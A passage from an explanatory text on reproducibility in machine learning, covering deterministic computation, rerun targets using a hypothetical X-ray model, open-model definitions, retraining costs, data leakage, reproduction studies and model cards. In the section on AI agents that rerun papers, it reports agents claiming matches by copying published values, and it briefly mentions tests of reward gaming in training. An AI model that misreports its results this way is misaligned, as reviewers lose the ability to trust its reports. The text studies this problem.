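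Batch-invariant routines don't by themselves produce identical results on different types of chip. Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse to address this. In their system, the order of addition depends only on the dimensions of the matrices. It avoids the GPU's specialised matrix units, because their internal rounding differs between generations and NVIDIA doesn't document it. It also avoids autotuning, the common practice of timing several routines on the local chip and keeping the fastest. When the researchers ran the same tuning search on three types of GPU, it selected the same routine for all three in only three of nine cases.

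ReproFuse produced bit-identical outputs for the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, on all three types of GPU in all seven test cases. The best earlier method did not match across all three GPUs in any of the cases. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as that method, though the earlier method was slow compared with ordinary processing. The result covers only the linear layers, so the outputs of other parts of a model may still differ between chips.

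AI agents, which use a language model to search, run code or call other programs, also vary between runs for reasons other than rounding. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a seed cannot keep a web page or a database entry from changing between two runs. To replay an agent's run, the operator has to record what each tool returned and feed the same responses back to the agent.

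*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the most ambitious published effort to control rounding, a set of routines meant to make the training and answers of a language model with 1.6 trillion weights reproducible to the last bit. Many cores would otherwise add to one total in an order that varies between runs, so each group of cores gets its own buffer and the program sums the buffers in a fixed order. The engineers also replaced NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication, which isn't batch-invariant, and mostly gave up a technique that speeds up small batches by splitting sums. They report that other optimisations made up for the lost speed in most major cases.

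DeepSeek made training deterministic mainly to help with debugging. If the error suddenly jumps at step 70,000, engineers can go back to the last checkpoint and run the same steps again. A jump that recurs probably comes from the data or the code, while one that doesn't recur points to a faulty chip. Without deterministic training, they could not tell a hardware fault from ordinary variation between runs.

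### Three targets for a rerun

A team that reruns the X-ray company's training could aim for bit-identical weights, a score within a stated range, or the same conclusion about the model. Each target requires different records and supports different claims.

Bit-identical weights from a repeated training run are the best evidence that a model came from the data and code in its records. Ordinary software has a similar practice called reproducible builds. Anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets exactly the same program, and can therefore detect tampering. Debian, a free operating system, is among the projects that have put a lot of work into this. Hatta wants the same for advanced AI because nobody can audit a trillion weights by reading them. He cites a study whose method exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial model, so the goal is achievable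 for at least some systems.

The drawback is that the team learns very little from a mismatch, because the test fails whether a new driver changed the last digit of one weight or a company swapped the training data.

For most buyers, a range of scores is more useful. Suppose the company trains the X-ray model five times with different seeds, and each run takes a day on one GPU. The five versions have sensitivities (the share of the 200 urgent cases each one catches) of 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. The mean is 0.90, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √[(0.02² + 0.01² + 0² + 0.01² + 0.02²) / 4], or about 0.016.

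If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a sixth run is

0.90 ± 2.776 × 0.0158 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 0.90 ± 0.048.

The factor 2.776 comes from the t-distribution, which is used because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The square root accounts for both the variation of the sixth run and the uncertainty in the mean. The sixth run should therefore score between about 0.85 and 0.95, catching 171 to 189 of the 200 urgent cases. An outside team that gets 0.87 has no reason for suspicion, but a score of 0.80 suggests that something is missing from the record or that the original result was wrong.

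The company should publish the range of scores before anyone attempts a rerun, and say what it varied between runs. Five runs with the same seed on the same GPU would show only the effect of rounding, and a rerun with another seed could easily fall outside their range. The company should also report all five scores. If it released the version that scored 0.92 and reported only that score, an outside team's rerun would probably score about 0.90, and the team might wrongly conclude that the company had cheated.

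This interval may be too wide for a hospital. The model misses 11 of 200 urgent patients at one end and 29 at the other. Twenty reruns with the same mean and spread would narrow the interval to about 0.87 to 0.93, but more reruns would not remove the variation between runs. The interval also does not account for how results might differ on new patients, since every run uses the same test images.

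Reaching the same conclusion is the loosest target and often the most informative, as in Gundersen's account of reproducibility. The company might decide that the model is good enough to reorder the queue if it catches at least 85% of urgent cases without flagging more than a fifth of the routine ones. It has to set these thresholds before seeing the results, because it could otherwise define "good enough" to fit almost any result. A team with its own code, GPUs and X-rays could then confirm or reject the company's conclusion, even if its model's weights were very different from the original ones.

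### Who can rerun the training

DeepSeek's deterministic routines help its own engineers repeat their work, but they don't let outsiders reproduce the model. DeepSeek (2026) releases V4's weights and code under the permissive MIT licence. Its model card describes the data for the main stage of training only as public information from the internet and licensed third-party datasets. Nobody can assemble the same 33 trillion tokens from that description. An outside team can usefully repeat the model's answers on its own machines, but it can't check how training produced them.

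People disagree about how much a developer must publish for a model to count as open. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers must describe all the data, including any they can't share, and say where others can get any that is public or for sale.

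The definition therefore does not require all the data themselves. The Open Source Initiative explains why in a set of questions and answers, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. It wants open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where privacy law often forbids sharing data, and argues that a detailed description would let a hospital build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' data. It says the definition enables full reproducibility without requiring it.

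Critics reply that an equivalent dataset is not the original. According to Hatta, the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free software, objects that the definition doesn't require developers to make the scientific process behind a system reproducible. Some members of the Debian community think most models that meet the definition would fail Debian's rules for free software.

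The X-ray model shows why a compromise is attractive. Its licence forbids publishing the images, so it could never be open source under the critics' standard. With good data information, a fourth hospital could train its own version to test the company's conclusion, and might learn more than it would from a perfect copy. The case for compromise is weaker for a model trained on web pages, because a developer can exaggerate the legal obstacles to sharing data that it prefers to keep secret. Outsiders then can't check the description against the data.

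According to Hatta, the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades models into three classes: Open Model, Open Tooling and, at the top, Open Science. The top class covers 17 components and requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. A buyer can learn more from such a grade than from a yes or no. Hatta objects that even the top class doesn't guarantee a bit-identical rebuild, since the same components can give different weights on different hardware. This is true, but it matters less to a team that is trying to reproduce scores within a range.

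Some developers publish nearly everything. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 and an update, Olmo 3.1, that December. Ai2's *Olmo 3* promises the "entire model flow", and Interconnects' *Olmo 3* lists the full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs among the material released. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five much smaller models on 30 November 2026, intended for studying how language models learn on modest hardware.

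Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, developed the language model Apertus. They publish its data preparation scripts, training code, evaluation tools and intermediate checkpoints, according to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*. The latest version, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026).

| Project | Recent releases | Size in weights | Main obstacle to an exact rerun |
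|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Olmo 3 (2025), Olmicro (2026) | 7 and 32 billion; 275 million to 2.7 billion | Computing cost of the 32-billion model |
| Apertus | Apertus 1.5 (2026) | 8 and 70 billion in the first version | Computing cost, and web data that owners may withdraw |
| Marin | Marin 32B (2025) | 32 billion | Changes of architecture, batch size and hardware during the run |

Reproducing a training run exactly can conflict with continuing to respect website owners' consent, and a developer then has to choose between them. The paper *Apertus* says that the model's developers used only openly available data and applied website owners' robots.txt exclusions retroactively, so an objection made later also removed pages collected earlier. A team that reruns the scripts in a few years and respects the objections in force by then will get a smaller dataset and a different model. To reproduce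 the original exactly, the team would need an archived copy of the data that includes pages whose owners have since objected.

### What retraining costs

The X-ray company can do five reruns, or even twenty, because each takes a day on one GPU. Public figures for Ai2's models allow a rough estimate of the cost for a large language model. The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open source LLMs* gives a training speed of over 1,800 tokens per second on each GPU for an earlier Ai2 model with 32 billion weights. *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*, also from The Decoder, gives the size of Olmo 3's training dataset as six trillion tokens. At that speed, one pass through the dataset would take about 930,000 GPU-hours, which would cost between $1.9 million and $2.8 million if a GPU rents for $2 to $3 an hour.

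Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights the model uses per token times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V4's larger version uses 49 billion weights per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so it needed about 8.4 times as much computation. By this estimate, training it would take 7.8 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million to $23 million. The largest Apertus model, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, would cost $10 million to $15 million by the same method. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two, because efficiency varies between designs and chips. They also leave out later training stages, failed attempts and staff.

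| Model | Estimated GPU-hours for one run | Estimated cost | Cost of five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 0.9 million | $1.9–2.8 million | $9–14 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion weights | 5.1 million | $10–15 million | $51–76 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8 million | $16–23 million | $78–117 million |

A well-funded public institute could afford to repeat Olmo 3's training once, but hardly anyone would spend about $100 million to find out how much DeepSeek-V4's scores vary between runs. Google's blog claims that anyone can reproduce Marin's training, and the permissions and records do allow it, but few people have the computers. Small models such as Olmicro partly solve this problem. The smallest Olmicro has less than a hundredth of the weights of the largest Olmo 3, so a university can train it several times and learn how much the results of one recipe vary, although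 a large model trained with the same recipe may vary more or less.

Checkpoints offer a cheaper way to test a large model itself. If training is deterministic and the developer has saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, an auditor can start from one, rerun the steps up to the next and compare the weights bit for bit. For DeepSeek-V4, that would cost around $20,000, compared with $20 million for the full run. A match would confirm only the steps that the auditor reran. The auditor would also need to see the training data for those steps, unless cryptographic proofs of training become practical.

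## Reporting test results so that others can obtain them

Testing a finished model takes far less computing than retraining it. One GPU can run the model on the X-ray company's 2,000 test images within minutes, so an outside team with the weights and the images can check the result the same day. But the score depends on many choices, most of which are easy to make in the model's favour.

### Setting up the test

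The company should make these choices before it sees any results. It picks the test patients and stores their images where the engineers who train the model can't open them. Then it writes down the measure, which here is sensitivity under the earlier limit of flagging at most a fifth of routine cases. Without that limit, the company could reach perfect sensitivity by flagging every image.

The model gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and engineers have to decide how high a score counts as urgent. If they try twenty cut-offs on the test images and keep the best, they have fitted the cut-off to those images, and the reported sensitivity will probably be too high. They should choose the cut-off on a separate validation set, which could be 5,000 of the 100,000 images, from patients who appear nowhere else. They should also use the validation set to decide when to stop training and which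 version to sell. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe researchers who break these rules by watching the test score to decide when to stop training, picking the best checkpoint from several attempts, or leaving difficult samples out of the test.

After the test, the company reports the scores from all five training runs, with their spread, and says which version it is selling. It also releases the test code, the logs and a file of predictions. For each test image, the file lists a code, the radiologists' label and the model's score. It contains no X-rays, so the company can probably share it even though its licence forbids publishing the images. Anyone can then recount the 180 urgent cases the model caught, count the false alarms or try another cut-off.

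### How far a second result may differ from 0.90

The model caught 180 of 200 urgent cases, a sensitivity of 0.90. A hospital wants to know how it will do on future patients, and 200 cases are only a sample. The usual 95% confidence interval is

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200), or about 0.86 to 0.94.

On similar patients, the model might miss 6 to 14 of every 100 urgent cases. If the hospital tests it on 200 of its own urgent cases, chance affects that sample too, and the hospital's result could reasonably fall between 0.84 and 0.96. Both calculations treat the images as independent, so including several images of one patient would make the true ranges wider. They also assume that new patients resemble the old ones. The company's dataset has no images from portable machines, so neither range applies to patients who can't leave their beds.

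This uncertainty does not apply when an auditor runs the same weights on the same images. The auditor should again get 180 detected cases, or perhaps 179 or 181 if rounding on a different chip moves a borderline image across the cut-off. If the auditor gets 172, a sensitivity of 0.86, the eight lost cases point to a fault in the pipeline, the chain of programs that loads and resizes the images, runs the model, applies the cut-off and counts the results. Sampling variation cannot explain the difference, even though 0.86 lies within the interval for new patients, because the auditor tested the same images.

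If the auditor's scores match those in the company's prediction file on every image, the fault must be in the cut-off, the labels or the counting. If all the scores differ, the auditor may have the wrong version of the weights or may be resizing the images differently.

| What the outside team does | Sensitivity to expect | Likely reasons for a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same weights on the same images | Almost exactly 0.90 | A fault in the pipeline |
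| Retrains the model and tests it on the same images | 0.85 to 0.95 | An incomplete training record or an error in the original result |
| Runs the same weights on 200 new urgent cases | 0.84 to 0.96 | Leakage in the original test, or different patients or scanners |

### Extra records for language models

Tests of language models require a longer record. Suppose the company adds a language model that runs on another firm's servers to summarise each patient's referral letter for the radiologist. It tests the model on 500 letters, and a second language model grades 470 of the summaries as accurate. To repeat this test, an outside team needs the full prompt, including any standing instructions and examples. It also needs the temperature and other sampling settings, the number of attempts the model had at each letter, and the exact version of the model. The team needs the same details for the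 grader, and some evidence that the grader agrees with doctors.

Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 that used language models for software engineering. Only 13.3% had none of the faults they looked for. Faults in the category that covers missing prompts, settings and weights appeared in 9.2%. Missing or vague version details for models, datasets or other software were much more common, at 32.2% overall and 40.8% in 2025.

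Version details matter most for hosted models. A name ending in "latest" refers to whichever model the provider currently offers. If the testers record only that name, a rerun six months later may test a different model, and nobody could tell whether a different score comes from the new model or from a mistake in the original test. A dated version number solves this only while the provider keeps that version running.

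Once the provider withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the test. Another team can still regrade the 500 summaries if the company saved them, but it can't find out how the model would have handled a new letter. The company should therefore save every output and grade at the time of the test. If it needs to defend its claim for years, it would do better to use a model whose weights it can download and keep.

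### Data leakage, and why a rerun doesn't reveal it

According to the datasheet for the X-rays, about half of the test images show patients who also appear in the training data. Suppose this is true of 100 of the 200 urgent cases, and the model catches 96 of them but only 84 of the other 100, for a total of 180. Anyone who reruns the company's code on the company's images will also get 180, because the rerun repeats the faulty split between training and test images. For new patients, the better estimate of the share caught is 0.84, with an interval of about 0.77 to 0.91. A hospital that expects to miss 10 urgent cases in 100 would probably miss about 16.

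In a thorough study of leakage, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan sort it into eight types in three groups: poor separation of training and test data, use of information the model shouldn't have, and test data that doesn't represent the cases the claim is about.

| Group | Type | How it could happen with the X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Poor separation | No separate test set | The company tests the model on images it used for training |
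| | Joint preprocessing | Engineers calculate a brightness correction from all 102,000 images, including the test images |
| | Joint feature selection | They choose which measurements to use after seeing which ones predict urgency in the test images |
| | Duplicates | A hospital exports one X-ray under two file names, and the copies end up on both sides |
| Illegitimate information | Illegitimate features | Some images show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so the model learns to find patients who already have treatment |
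| Mismatch with the claim | Temporal leakage | The company trains on images from 2023 and tests on images from 2019, but claims to predict future cases |
| | Non-independence | Other images of the test patients are in the training data |
| | Sampling bias | The test set leaves out portable machines, but the company claims the model works for all adults |

The effects vary a lot. A shared brightness correction might barely change the score, while a model that had learned to rely on chest drains could be useless for untreated patients.

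*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathered reviews that found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. One review of legal research found faults in 156 of 171 papers. Two radiology reviews found faults in 16 of 62 papers and 39 of 50 papers.

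The total shows that leakage is widespread, but it can't show what share of papers have it, because the reviewers used different methods to choose papers and look for errors. The preprint of the survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), describes its count as a lower bound.

In *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, Kapoor and Narayanan also report their own check of 12 civil war prediction papers that shared complete code and data. They found leakage in four, the only four that claimed machine learning predicted civil war better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were no longer substantively better.

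They could not have found any of the four errors from the papers alone. Sharing code did not prevent the mistakes, but it let someone else find them. Without shared code, leakage can go unnoticed for years. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* gathered over 600 citations before anyone discovered leakage in it.

Because of such cases, Kapoor and Narayanan reject the usual definition of reproducibility, under which a result caused by a bug can count as reproducible. They would call a result irreproducible if an error in the analysis changes the finding. They propose a "model info sheet", in which researchers argue, point by point, that their test has no leakage. The X-ray company would have to justify the claim that no test patient appears in the training data, and in doing so would probably find that some do.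 A dishonest company could still lie on the sheet, and outsiders can verify its claims only if they can rerun the analysis.

### How often outsiders get the reported result

Few people have tried to reproduce large numbers of AI papers, because each attempt can take days. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) covers attempts to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff wrote his own code for each paper without looking at the original code, which ACM would call replication. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) met that threshold.

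The year of publication made no significant difference to whether Raff could reproduce a paper. He remarks that one could conclude either that there is no reproducibility crisis or that it has lasted for decades. He was more likely to reproduce papers that gave their settings and papers that he needed to read fewer times. The link with rereading is partly circular, since people reread papers they are struggling to implement. The papers also reflected Raff's own interests, and Gundersen and colleagues think that his experience with similar methods made his success rate too high.

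Their own study had the opposite bias in expertise, because a small team worked through unfamiliar topics. The team succeeded at least partly with six of seven papers that shared code and data and five of fifteen that shared only data, though a partial success could mean that only one experiment matched. Poor documentation of data was the most damaging fault. The team failed with all five papers whose dataset didn't match the version online and all four that didn't explain how they had split the data. Untidy or incomplete code mattered much less, as long as the team could read it.

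The two success rates have wide 95% intervals, from about 49% to 97% for papers with code and data, and from 15% to 58% for papers with data only.

These small numbers support a much larger estimate. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had a language model read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. They then applied the two success rates from the earlier study. In 2024, another 27% of papers had open data but no code, so the estimate is

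0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%, or about 64%.

The same calculation for 2014 gives 28%. Nobody reran the experiments in any of the 56,800 papers, so the rise from 28% to 64% is the rise in sharing, converted into a reproduction rate with figures from 22 older papers. The estimate for 2024 would range from 35% if both success rates were at the bottom of their intervals to 78% if both were at the top. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is highly uncertain, but the growth in sharing is much better established.

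Hicsonmez and colleagues seem to contradict even that. They studied 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025 at five conferences, three of which Coakley and colleagues also covered, and concluded that code sharing fell markedly in 2025. Both studies could be right, because they overlap only up to 2024. They also measured different things. Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as having open code if its text mentioned a link, while Hicsonmez and colleagues downloaded the code and had a language model inspect it. For 2024 papers at the three shared conferences, Hicsonmez and colleagues found a probable code link in 84%, could download something from 62%, and found training or test code in only 49%.

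The fall is smaller than they suggest. By their counts, at the four conferences that met in both 2024 and 2025, the share of papers with training code fell from 45% to 40%, but the share with either training or test code fell only from 49% to 48%, and at ICML that share rose slightly. Some of the decline may also be temporary. NeurIPS, the largest of the conferences, meets in December, and the researchers were collecting citation counts by January 2026, so some teams may not have uploaded their code yet. Even so, the loss of training code matters because outsiders need it to look for leakage.

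The best recent evidence comes from *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), in which five people independently reran the main results of 36 ICML 2026 papers, 1,463 results in all. Matches were judged by the same kind of prediction interval as in the X-ray retraining example, with a minimum tolerance of 1%. The published figure was compatible with the reruns for 70.3% of the results and incompatible for 12.5%. Missing files, software conflicts or faulty code prevented reruns of another 12.7%, and the rest needed too much computing power or access that was restricted.

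| Study | Papers | What the researchers did | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | 255, from 1984–2017 | Wrote new code from the text | 63.5% of papers reproduced |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 22, from 2012, 2014 and 2016 | Used shared code and data where available | 6 of 7 with code and data, 5 of 15 with data only |
| Coakley and colleagues | 56,800, from 2014–2024 | Searched the text for signs of sharing | Estimated rate up from 28% to 64% |
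| Hicsonmez and colleagues | 55,377, from 2021–2025 | Downloaded and inspected code | Less training code in 2025 |
| Wang and colleagues | 36, from 2026 | Reran the released code | 70.3% of results compatible |

The 63.5% and 70.3% in the table don't show a trend, because Raff counted papers and worked without their code, whereas Wang and colleagues counted individual results and selected only papers with usable code. Of the 742 highlighted papers they started from, only 241 had code and weren't purely theoretical.

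### Checklists, badges and checks of logs

Most leading AI conferences now ask researchers to submit a reproducibility checklist with their papers. NeurIPS introduced the first in 2019. Coakley and colleagues compared how quickly seven kinds of documentation improved at five conferences before and after each introduced a checklist or similar guideline. Improvement was faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, which is no better than chance. Code sharing had already been growing for years. The only consistent gain was in descriptions of hardware, which are among the easiest details to add.

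Checklists may still be useful despite this result. By 2024, 91% of papers used open datasets, so that share could hardly keep rising at its old rate. A checklist may also have sustained an improvement that would otherwise have slowed, which the comparison can't detect. But there is little evidence that a checklist alone has a large effect.

Papers receive badges after someone has inspected their materials. Three of ACM's five badges cover only whether the code and data are available, working or reusable, so a paper can earn all three without anyone confirming its results. Siddiq and colleagues found that 17 of 34 badged papers from 2025 still had missing or vague version details, compared with 52 of the 135 without a badge. The badged papers don't look better, though the groups are too small to show that they are worse. Code that runs during the inspection may fail a year later because nobody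 recorded which versions of other software it needs.

*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) proposes that journals award badges after publication, when independent researchers submit a successful reproduction or replication. It also proposes that journals and conference proceedings host the records, because outside websites can disappear. Papers with Code, a popular site that linked papers to code and scores, closed in mid-2025, and many links that outsiders had contributed were lost.

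Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a lighter check that doesn't require researchers to release their full code. Researchers would submit training logs, the model's outputs and the short program that calculates the score, and a reviewer would rerun the calculation. Five experienced reviewers who tried this needed about 5 minutes for a simple program and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. For the X-ray model, the reviewer would recount the 180 cases from the prediction file. This quick check would catch mistakes in calculation or copying, but not a forged file. Hicsonmez and colleagues also acknowledge that checking logs doesn't fully prevent leakage.

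Supplying ready-to-run software also helps. Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, watched 47 people each try to run a method from computational social science. The success rate was 72% with the original documentation, 84% with improved documentation, and 90% with both improved documentation and a ready-made software environment. These differences could be due to chance, but adding the environment significantly reduced errors caused by the published materials, while better documentation alone did not.

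### AI agents that rerun papers

Coding agents have made reruns much easier. Wang and colleagues had four AI models attempt the 1,029 results that people had been able to reproduce. Using the original code, the agents reproduced 76.4% of them on average, from 67.6% for the weakest model to 89.2% for the strongest. The researchers also had an agent prepare a package for each paper, with repaired code, installation instructions, scripts to run each experiment and a guide to the choices involved. With these packages, the average rose to 92.6%, and the weakest model reached 90.8%.

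Many of the original failures therefore came from gaps in the released materials. In one paper's code, a faulty program gave all 10,000 validation images the same label, so nobody could have obtained the published error of 2.303 from the code as released. Repairing the program reduced the model's error from 8.898 to 2.288, close to the published figure.

Preparing a package cost about $140 per paper in AI model fees. Trying to reproduce the results from the original code cost between $11 and $97 per paper, depending on the model. Neither figure includes GPU time. These fees are very low compared with the cost of the 40 hours of work that Gundersen and colleagues allowed for each paper.

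Other agents have done far worse. *PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that plans and reruns a paper's experiments. On 40 papers from several sciences, 47% of its plans never ran a command. For ten prominent ICML papers, it ran 132 plans and matched the published number in only 19. Reruns that involved training passed least often, at 11%, while those that only ran an already trained model passed 39% of the time.

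The two sets of figures are less contradictory than they look, because the studies tested agents on different kinds of results. Wang and colleagues used only results that people had already reproduced, and gave the agents up to 24 hours and eight powerful GPUs per paper. Measured against all 1,463 original results, their 76.4% would be about 54%. Lin and colleagues used the papers' claims, whether or not anyone had reproduced them. When an agent fails, the paper may be wrong, but it is at least as likely that the agent lacked a file, time or skill.

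Reported successes also need checking. In one round, agents produced 3,473 numbers from original code that matched the published ones, but a separate auditing program rejected 330 of them as invalid, for instance because the agent had copied a value or calculated something else. The agents could see the published figures, which made it easier to steer towards them. People then checked 818 outcomes by hand and found 39 invalid ones, of which the better of two AI auditors had missed eight and the other 15. An agent's report that it reproduced a result is therefore useful only with the logs and outputs that let someone else confirm it.

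An honest agent that reran the X-ray company's test would get 180 of 200 and report a match despite the leak. To find the leak, someone would have to ask the agent to compare the patient codes in the training and test lists. The comparison takes seconds and needs no GPU, provided the company kept both lists.

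## Describing the finished model to those who use it

A hospital considering the X-ray model will probably not rerun its test, let alone its training. Its radiologists want to know what the model is for, how well it works on patients like theirs and when to ignore it. Most of the answers are in the datasheet, the training record and the test report, but few radiologists have time to search three long technical documents. Developers therefore also write a description of the finished model, and can choose from several formats.

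### Model cards, FactSheets and system cards

The best-known format is the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a one- to two-page record with nine parts: model details, intended use, factors that may affect how well it works, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

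They wanted developers to break the results down by group, because a good average can hide a serious failure. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and nothing in the developers' documentation would have warned a buyer. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

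Breaking results down by one characteristic at a time may not be enough. In a sample card for a smile-detection model, Mitchell and colleagues found that the model missed a larger share of men's smiles than women's, but among older men, an unusually large share of the smiles it reported weren't there. They also asked for results by equipment and surroundings, such as the type of camera or the lighting; for X-rays, the equivalent is the make of scanner.

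Two months earlier, a team at IBM had proposed a broader document in *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018). They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states in writing that its product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. A FactSheet covers the whole AI service delivered to the customer, which may contain several models. The team chose this scope partly because safe components can combine into an unsafe system. The customers are also mostly software developers, who often know less about machine learning than the supplier.

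The questions cover purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage, meaning the history of the data, models and retraining. Every change to the service requires a new version of the FactSheet. The supplier may add test results but never delete them, which would prevent it from dropping a bad result.

System cards also cover more than the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising them, on the argument that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that Anthropic's system-level documentation for Claude 4.5 covered cyberattack tests, studies of the model's inner workings and investigations of whether it gamed its rewards in training.

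| | Model card | FactSheet | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Anyone choosing a model or affected by it | Software developers who buy an AI service | Customers, safety researchers and regulators |
| Scope | One trained model | A whole service, perhaps with several models | A released system, its safeguards and its safety tests |
| Author | The model's developer | The supplier, with details from the makers of components | The system's developer, sometimes with results from outside testers |

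The X-ray company needs the wider scope because its product also includes the queue software and the language model that summarises referral letters. If the queue software puts every image it can't read at the bottom of the queue, an urgent patient may wait for hours, even if the image model's card is accurate.

### A card for the X-ray model

The company's card might include these entries:

| Part | Entry |
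|---|---|
| Model | Version 2, a neural network that gives each chest X-ray a score for urgency |
| Intended use | Moving likely urgent images up the queue for adult patients; a radiologist still reads every image |
| Uses to avoid | Diagnosis; children; images from portable machines; removing low-scoring images from the queue |
| Measure | Share of urgent cases caught, at a cut-off chosen to flag at most a fifth of routine images |
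| Test data | 2,000 images from three hospitals; results below leave out patients who also appear in the training data |
| Known limits | No test on patients too ill to leave their beds; few urgent cases from hospital C, which uses a different make of scanner |
| Related records | Datasheet, training record and test report for version 2 |

The card also needs the results by hospital and patient group:

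| Group | Urgent cases | Caught | Share caught, with approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 84 | 84% (77–91%) |
| Hospital A | 55 | 50 | 91% (83–99%) |
| Hospital B | 30 | 25 | 83% (70–97%) |
| Hospital C | 15 | 9 | 60% (35–85%) |
| Under 65 | 40 | 36 | 90% (81–99%) |
| 65 and over | 60 | 48 | 80% (70–90%) |

The overall figure is 84% instead of the original 90% because it leaves out the cases affected by data leakage.

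Hospital C had only 15 urgent cases, too few to tell whether the model's true rate there is nearer 40% or 80%. But chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap between hospitals A and C, so a hospital with the same scanners as C should test the model on its own images before using it. Older patients at hospital C might account for only eight or nine of the urgent cases, too few for a useful percentage. The company would do better to report the count for that group and say that it doesn't know the rate.

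The company should report false alarms by hospital too. A cut-off that flags a fifth of routine images on average might flag a tenth at one hospital and a third at another, where radiologists would soon learn to ignore the flags.

### What published cards contain

Few published cards are this specific. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111, or 43%, had a card, though those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They used an automated keyword search to identify which sections of each card its author had filled in.

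| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Authors mostly described how they made the model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. Even when a card had an evaluation section, the results tended to be averages over the whole test set, which Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to avoid. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses discussed improper uses.

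These figures are four years old. In 2025, Mamirov and colleagues looked at 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation measures in over 90% and some information about safety tests in about 65%, though many of the safety entries were superficial. Practice may have improved, but the difference may also reflect sampling, because Mamirov and colleagues chose a varied set of cards, while Liang and colleagues counted everything on the site, including thousands of abandoned experiments.

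In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compiled 43 requirements for what model cards should contain, drawing on 26 ethics guidelines, three documentation formats, three studies of cards and ten actual cards. They grouped the requirements under reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence. All ten cards described the quality of the data, training or results. None explained how the developer protected the model against attack or the privacy of people in the data, although the guidelines often include both requirements. Five of the ten came from a list of cards praised in earlier studies, so a typical card probably omits more.

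Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card affects a model's popularity. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none. Each card took about 40 minutes. They then compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

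In one batch (16 models), downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the other (26 models), downloads rose by 2.2%, about as much as in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the larger batch, but this is not very convincing, because they added the two sets of cards only a week apart, so the holiday fell in both follow-up periods. Overall, they found a moderate association between detailed cards and downloads. However, downloads measure popularity, and a persuasive card for a dangerous model could also raise them.

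### Scoring developers on what they disclose

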